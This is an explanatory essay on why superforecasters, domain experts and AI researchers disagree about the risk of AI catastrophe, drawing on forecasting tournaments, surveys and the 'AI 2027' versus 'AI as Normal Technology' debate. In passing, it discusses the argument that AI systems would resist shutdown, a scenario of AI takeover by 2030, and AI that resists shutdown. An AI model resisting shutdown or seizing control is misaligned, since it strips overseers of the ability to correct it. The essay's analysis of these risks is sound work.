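The two are closer together than when they started only after six discoveries. People who reason correctly can therefore move apart for a long time as they learn more, so a growing gap doesn't show that either person is ignoring the evidence.

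Different priors explain only part of the disagreement, because the participants also disagreed about what counts as evidence. One example is the argument that almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown. How much this should change a forecast depends on how easily people could have come up with an equally convincing argument if AI were safe. A concerned forecaster might see a 90% chance that such an argument would exist if AI is dangerous and an 18% chance if it isn't, so the argument multiplies their odds of danger by 5. A skeptic who has watched many clever theories fail might put the second number at 75%, which lowers the multiplier to 1.2. If the concerned forecaster starts at 10% and the skeptic at 0.1%, the argument moves them to 36% and 0.12%, and the ratio between their estimates grows from 100 to about 300.

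Several skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments. Blake said that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. Gus was very suspicious of thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Stella, who was in the concerned group, said one of the skeptics' best points was that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" often turn out wrong.

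The skeptics' conditional forecasts fit this description. A demonstration of dangerous capabilities would sharply raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would greatly reassure the concerned group but wouldn't change the median skeptic's estimate. A low prior alone can't explain this pattern, because someone with a low prior and ordinary trust in theory would still revise their odds by about the same factor as the concerned group. This is probably the study's best evidence that worldviews matter, but it isn't conclusive. The median skeptic feared misuse slightly more than intentional harm by AI, and a solution to alignment matters less to anyone who sees misuse as the main danger.

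### Arguments with many steps

Three skeptics said that they disagreed with the concerned group mainly about how many things would have to go wrong. Somebody has to build AI far beyond human ability, it has to have harmful goals, people have to miss the danger, and so on. The chance of all the steps happening is the product of their individual chances, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. Six necessary steps at 50% each give 1.6%. Even at 80% each, they give only 26%, so someone who thinks every step is likely can still consider the outcome unlikely.

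Teshi, a concerned participant, called this style of reasoning "default-success" because it assumes that things go well unless every step goes wrong. Teshi preferred "default-failure," which assumes that humanity survives only if a series of things all go right. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving and a 74% chance of catastrophe.

These two descriptions can't both be correct and complete. If catastrophe requires all six steps, it won't happen if any one of them fails to occur. The truth may be a mixture, with several routes to catastrophe that each have several steps. Ten independent routes with a 1.6% chance each would give a total risk of about 15%. The total would be lower for real routes, which would overlap because most of them need the same highly capable AI.

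The steps in a single route also depend on one another, which usually raises the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the six steps is 90% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because if the first few steps go wrong, AI is almost certainly hard to control and the remaining steps are likely too. Forecasters avoid this error only if they can really imagine a world in which the first five steps have already gone wrong before they judge the sixth.

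People can also change their risk estimate by dividing the argument into more or fewer steps. If a step with a 50% chance is split into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 71%. Anyone who gives each part 50% has halved the risk just by describing it in more detail. Wesley thought the case for danger was short: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. A skeptic could break each of those claims into five. An argument's length is therefore weak evidence against it until both sides agree on the conditional probabilities, which depend on what they think AI would do.

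### Normal technology and AI 2027

Two widely read works from April 2025 develop similar starting points at length. In one, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. Their reference class for AI is general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, and they expect each stage to have its own speed limit.

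Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades while people and organizations stay in control. Electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only after owners redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, for instance, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

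*AI as Normal Technology* attaches no probabilities to these predictions. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay (2025), it argues that estimates of AI risk lack a foundation like the actuarial data behind insurance prices. The essay therefore disagrees with the concerned group about more than the size of the risk, since it doubts that any such estimate deserves much weight in policy.

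*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, described it as a narrative forecast in which AGI arrives by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain when they published it.

Under the multiplication rule, each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. Eli Lifland acknowledged this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said his team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were useful even when any particular one was unlikely. An event that doesn't match the story is therefore weak evidence against the underlying view that AI will soon start improving itself. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*,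 the team expects this within two to ten years and thinks the resulting systems would make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the disagreement is this deep. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost self-evident to the people who hold them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considered self-improvement a crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. They had left it out because they think the main limits on AI's power are external, such as the need for real-world experience and the slowness of organizations to change, and a system can't remove these limits by redesigning itself. They also warn that mixing the two views may produce an inconsistent one, and that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong "wholesale."

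Views on AI's economic effects and views on its safety may be easier to separate than this suggests. In the same article, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic arguments barely overlap with their safety arguments, so a reader can accept one set without the other. The writer Derek Thompson did roughly that. He praised the essay and agreed that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far, but considered its risks abnormal enough to justify government limits on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, especially if governments could make society more resilient instead.

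That exchange is about who has the burden of proof before a government acts, and two people who agreed exactly on the risk could still have it. People who disagree about the risk can also support the same policies. One participant in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

Others object to comparing AI to electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. The objection seems right, because *AI 2027* also predicts gradual effects at first.

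*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out beliefs shared by authors from both teams. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that the result wouldn't be normal at all if such systems arrived within a decade. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both teams consider alignment unsolved and think that today's AI shouldn't control critical systems and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

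They still disagreed about when strong AGI would arrive. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than they had estimated in April. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The statement came out of a two-day workshop where members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. The 2023 collaboration had also failed to find strong disagreements with its questions for 2030. This makes the worldview hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test, because two people who expect the same things to happen in the next few years can't learn from those years which of them is right.

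Self-improvement is the only development that both teams treat as informative. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity." METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which counts against the expectation that research will stay slow. The estimate doesn't settle the argument, because people still direct that research and Narayanan and Kapoor's case never depended on slow progress inside laboratories.

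### What podcast guests disagree about

People may differ in their basic moral assumptions, such as how bad extinction would be or how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of progress. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

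Two AI models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model combined their answers. The models labeled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment, and added premises the guests left unstated. Two people then checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

The researchers next paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to identify the root disagreements, meaning those that settling some other point first wouldn't resolve. The table compares the kinds of premise the guests used with the kinds they disagreed about.

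| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up two-thirds of the root disagreements. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and good AI systems to contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks systems will modify themselves and people would get no second chance after a failure.

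Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether an artificial relationship can be as good as a human one. About a third of the disagreements there were about values, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The contrast suggests that the method can detect moral disputes.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts. Most of these pairs also never debated each other, so a short conversation might have cleared up some of their differences. The guests left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, and the models had to infer them. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the dispute over extinction is mainly moral.

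The study is much weaker evidence against differences in worldview, because its categories don't separate worldviews from beliefs about AI. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to disasters that nobody can undo. The models labeled this a disagreement about facts, but it is about which reference class to use. Koçak and colleagues themselves sum up the debate as whether AI is an artifact that its makers can anticipate and control or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee, which is close to a difference in worldview.

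Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Pessimists needed slightly more, which fits the skeptics' complaint about long arguments, but the difference is far too small to make their conclusions hundreds of times less likely.

### Are the experts more worried about everything?

If differences in general worldview explain why forecasters disagree about AI risk, they should also disagree about other dangers. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear and biological ones, and that the difference was much larger for AI. The disagreement across all the risks supports the hypothesis, but the larger difference for AI shows that general worldview can't be the whole explanation.

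The medians give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement over AI a general outlook could explain. The experts' median forecast of a catastrophe from any cause was a little over twice the superforecasters'. If a general outlook produced that whole difference, it would account for 46% of the gap over AI catastrophe on a logarithmic scale. That figure is too high, because the forecasts for any cause include AI. Subtracting the AI forecasts leaves about 8% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters, so the two groups hardly differ on the risk from other causes.

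For extinction, a fivefold difference between the experts (about 3%) and the superforecasters (0.6%) remains after subtracting the risk from AI. These numbers are crude, because medians don't subtract exactly and the AI figures come only from AI specialists, while the totals come from all the experts. But they suggest that the general disagreement is much more about whether a disaster could kill everyone than about how often disasters kill a tenth of humanity. This fits with the 2023 skeptics' insistence that people are hard to wipe out, and with LEAP's superforecasters giving a smaller AI disaster a higher probability than the experts do.

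On this evidence, a general outlook could explain a good part of the disagreement about extinction but little of the disagreement about AI killing a tenth of humanity. Even its role in the disagreement about extinction is uncertain, since many of the tournament's experts had chosen to work on threats to humanity's survival, presumably because they already took them seriously. A better test would ask the same people unrelated questions that resolve within a few years, such as how fast other new technologies will spread, and check whether their answers predict their estimates of AI risk.

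## The forecasters and their track records

People who choose to work on a danger usually take it seriously before they start. In a hypothetical class of 1,000 computer science students, 100 think AI could cause a catastrophe and 900 don't. If a quarter of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI safety research, the field gains 25 worried researchers and nine who aren't worried. Of these researchers, 74% would be worried, compared with 10% of the original class, even if nobody had changed their mind.

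Agreement among researchers who chose a subject because they already agreed about it is weaker evidence than agreement among people who came to it for other reasons. The worried researchers may still be right, since they may have chosen the field because they came across a good argument, and people who were worried before they entered a field can still do accurate work in it.

Career choices can also push opinion the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. People who think the technology is overrated tend to work on something else, and those who think it will kill people may refuse to build it. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on short-run questions, and the safest forecast over a few months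 is often that little will change.

### Recruiting the two sides

The organizers of the 2023 collaboration deliberately chose participants for their opinions, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either opinion is. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants came from referrals by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), and from the wider effective altruism community, which has long treated AI risk as a priority. The funder's staff also recommended the skeptics' extra reading, and under the rules, a panel of the funder's researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

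Members of one community read the same essays and hear the same arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, eleven people count as fewer than two independent forecasters. Nobody measured r for the concerned group. A similar adjustment may apply to the skeptics, since all of them came from the same tournament and nine were superforecasters.

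Critics worry that the skeptics know too little about AI, and some of the skeptics were frank about this. Blake, forecasting the price of computation, wrote "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here" and invited corrections. Eve relied on crude estimates of current trends. Peter McCluskey made a similar complaint about the 2022 tournament, where he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, even among the experts.

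Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that when Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labor was more than 69 years later than the median date for high-level machine intelligence. Yet a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The review adds that experts have no track record on AGI, however much they know about today's systems.

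The two groups may also have differed in temperament, though neither took a personality test. The organizers noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, which suggested that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

Even among people with long careers in computer science, estimates of AI risk cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why.

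Field emailed about 1,090 people and roughly 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. About 9%, or ten people at most, were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program that supported the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four safety concepts, then their agreement with nine statements. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

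The table covers six of the statements. It gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each one, and each group's average answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
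| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Answers tended to cluster around two views, which Field calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who expected AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think that humans could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risks.

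Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the concerned group's case, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

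Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read that research, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern. So would a third factor, such as working alongside people who worry about AI and use AI safety terms. The familiarity test also tests knowledge of vocabulary that mostly worried people coined, and people who know that vocabulary may be more likely to share the worry whether or not it is justified.

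The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23. Squaring this number shows that about 5% of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. Some of the correlation may come from the handful of safety researchers, who know the terms because of their job. Field also notes that people interested in AI safety were perhaps more likely to reply.

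The survey included a small experiment that could have shown which way the influence runs. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of coming AI progress, or an ordinary magazine article about AI. Afterward, respondents were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and each spent at most five minutes on it, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

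The 2023 collaboration was a longer test. Its skeptics barely changed their estimates after weeks of work that included reading Holden Karnofsky's long series of essays on the case for AI risk, so unfamiliarity with the arguments wasn't what kept them skeptical. But the organizers had recruited people who remained skeptical after months of discussion in the tournament, so unfamiliarity may still matter among AI researchers in general.

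### When peers change their minds

For both groups in the collaboration, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their risk estimates. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's risk estimate would reach 5%.

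One possible reason is deference. If people adopt the opinions of colleagues they respect, a belief can spread through a group without any new evidence. The other is that a colleague's change of mind is a sign that something important has happened, such as a breakthrough in alignment or an alarming incident. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the second explanation more likely, but they had no data to distinguish the two.

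The participants' forecasts give their view some support. A skeptic who copied the superforecasters would move to at least 5%, but the median skeptic would move only to 1%. A concerned participant who copied the alignment researchers would go from 25% to about 12.5%, but the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, perhaps because only a breakthrough could make three of these five people change so much. The comparison is rough because these are medians of ten-minute forecasts. A better test would be to show forecasters the new evidence first, and then ask whether their colleagues' reaction to it would change their estimates further.

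Forecasters who treat colleagues' opinions as evidence still have to decide whose opinions count. The median skeptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs. The concerned group would adjust somewhat if superforecasters changed their estimates, but much less than if alignment researchers did. If people on each side discount the other side's reasoning this heavily, even a large change in their opponents' views may not sway them.

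### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. (That count presumably treats each date within a question separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
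|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition math problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Their median date for an AI gold medal at the olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

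Under Bayes' rule, each result strengthens the case for the experts' view of AI progress, relative to the superforecasters', by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, which ranges from 2.2 to 3.7. The four results largely reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so their combined strength is probably much closer to that of one result than to the product of all four ratios. That product is about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent.

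Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year was 0.60 million tons, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on all of these questions, which made them more accurate on energy but less accurate on AI. This looks more like a general tendency than special insight into either subject.

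Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and the rules do well on both. Using the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

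The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This was true for every risk it examined, and none of the correlations were statistically significant. Superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting their colleagues' answers rather than events.

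Forecasting accuracy and estimates of AI risk could still be related. Luck strongly affects a score based on 38 questions, and this noise pushes correlations toward zero. The score also mixes questions about energy with questions about AI, which could hide whether people who foresaw AI progress tend to give higher estimates of AI risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

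### Who expected fast progress?

Experts haven't always been better than professional forecasters at predicting AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began running in 2021. Forecasters in the first contest expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Models did far better. The forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest, and experts underestimated it even more.

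Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Todd says readers would have done quite well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

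| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company has $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
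| Todd: the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, is 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd, who is on LEAP's panel, had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most forecasters, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Todd thinks the errors came partly from uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Overall, events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison.

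The comparison helps show who leaned in the right direction, but it isn't a controlled test, because the groups mostly answered different questions and Todd chose which forecasts to include. Company leaders also know about unreleased models, and they have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress, though they would have looked foolish if progress had slowed. A period of accelerating AI progress favors people who habitually expect speed, just as the tournament's energy questions favored people who expect delay.

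Forecasters were better at predicting AI's effect on the wider economy than its math scores, which some of them underestimated. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one.

### What a good record says about 2100

For AI to cause a catastrophe, somebody must build a sufficiently capable system, and that system must then cause a disaster. Benchmark forecasts test beliefs about capability, on which the two sides differ less than one might expect. The median skeptic in 2023 already thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. Becoming certain of this would therefore barely raise the skeptic's estimate of catastrophe, though expecting it sooner might raise it more. Math test scores also don't measure what a system would do with its abilities or how governments would respond.

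Accuracy on geopolitical questions is an equally indirect guide to accuracy on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the average question was open for 214 days in the forecasting competition where superforecasters showed their skill. The period from the 2022 tournament to 2100 is more than 130 times as long. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says that exceptional skill in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and that subject experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field.

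*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on accuracy over longer periods, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On some questions, experts' 25-year forecasts still beat a simple extrapolation of past rates, though they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts.

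Tetlock and colleagues found that as forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no short-range advantage. A group that clearly does better on a subject's short-run questions may therefore keep some of its lead over decades. This gives slight support to AI experts, who were less wrong than superforecasters about benchmarks in 2022, although the contests that began in 2021 had the opposite result. The study is weak evidence about AI, however, because it deliberately used things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and few people would now say that AI changes slowly.

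The study also shows how much a long-range forecasting record can depend on one event. The same forecasts would have given the experts a larger advantage if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and no advantage if there had been a nuclear war before then.

Older predictions are hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to score, and it could be hard to find out whether even the precise ones had come true. Famous successes and failures don't help much, since writers choose whichever examples suit their argument. According to the article, published on Open Philanthropy's website, the best approach would be to collect many forecasts under controlled conditions and wait a decade or more.

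Even waiting wouldn't settle much about catastrophe forecasts. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%. If none happens, the evidence favors the lower forecast by only 1.25 to 1, because the first person gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the second gave it 80%. Survival until 2030 would be much weaker evidence. Based on the tournament's median forecasts for that date, it would favor the superforecasters over the AI experts by about 1.003 to 1. A catastrophe would strongly favor the higher forecast, but probably nobody would be scoring the forecasts afterward.

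Forecasters who were right about AI's capabilities may do worse on the questions that come next. Nardo (2026) argues this in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, based on the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind *AI 2027*. In a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and AI agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a larger surge of AI propaganda than the one that came, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, which never appeared. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently.

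Nardo's explanation is that people can predict capabilities by extending a steady trend, but no comparable trend shows how voters will react to an AI disaster or whether the United States and China will negotiate. These political questions matter more as AI becomes more powerful. The evidence comes mostly from one forecaster, but the argument is plausible because whether a dangerous system leads to a catastrophe depends partly on what governments do. Most of Kokotajlo's political errors were predictions of too much change.

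Superforecasters earned their reputation in politics by predicting fairly ordinary events over months. That record may not give them an advantage in predicting how a government would respond to an AI system that resists shutdown, because such a response would have no close precedent. A good estimate of AI catastrophe needs accurate views of both the technology and the political response over decades, and neither group has a record that covers all of that.

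### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems caught up with leading human forecasters on short-run questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July, reports that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. ForecastBench is the institute's continuing comparison of AI and human forecasts. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models that search for information, break a question into parts and produce separate forecasts. It ranked slightly above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

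The comparison has a serious gap because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little judgment, and that AI systems may simply be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the concern about copying is reasonable.

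A separate contest with more recent human forecasts had a similar result. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, they had won by about 20 points. All 297 scored questions in the spring round resolved between January and May, according to Metaculus.

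Many of the most useful questions about catastrophe are conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Researchers are now testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game where, unlike in the real world, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

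AI systems that make forecasts have also had trouble predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to one in September. The AI systems match superforecasters on other subjects but evidently share their difficulty in predicting AI, perhaps because the systems learn from human forecasts or because both extrapolate from past rates of change.

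The AI systems' catastrophe estimates also differ from those of the superforecasters they have caught up with. The four models on the institute's dashboard give a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13% in 2022. Four years of AI progress may account for some of the difference. Still, both groups have good records on short-run questions, so such a record is not enough by itself to validate either estimate.
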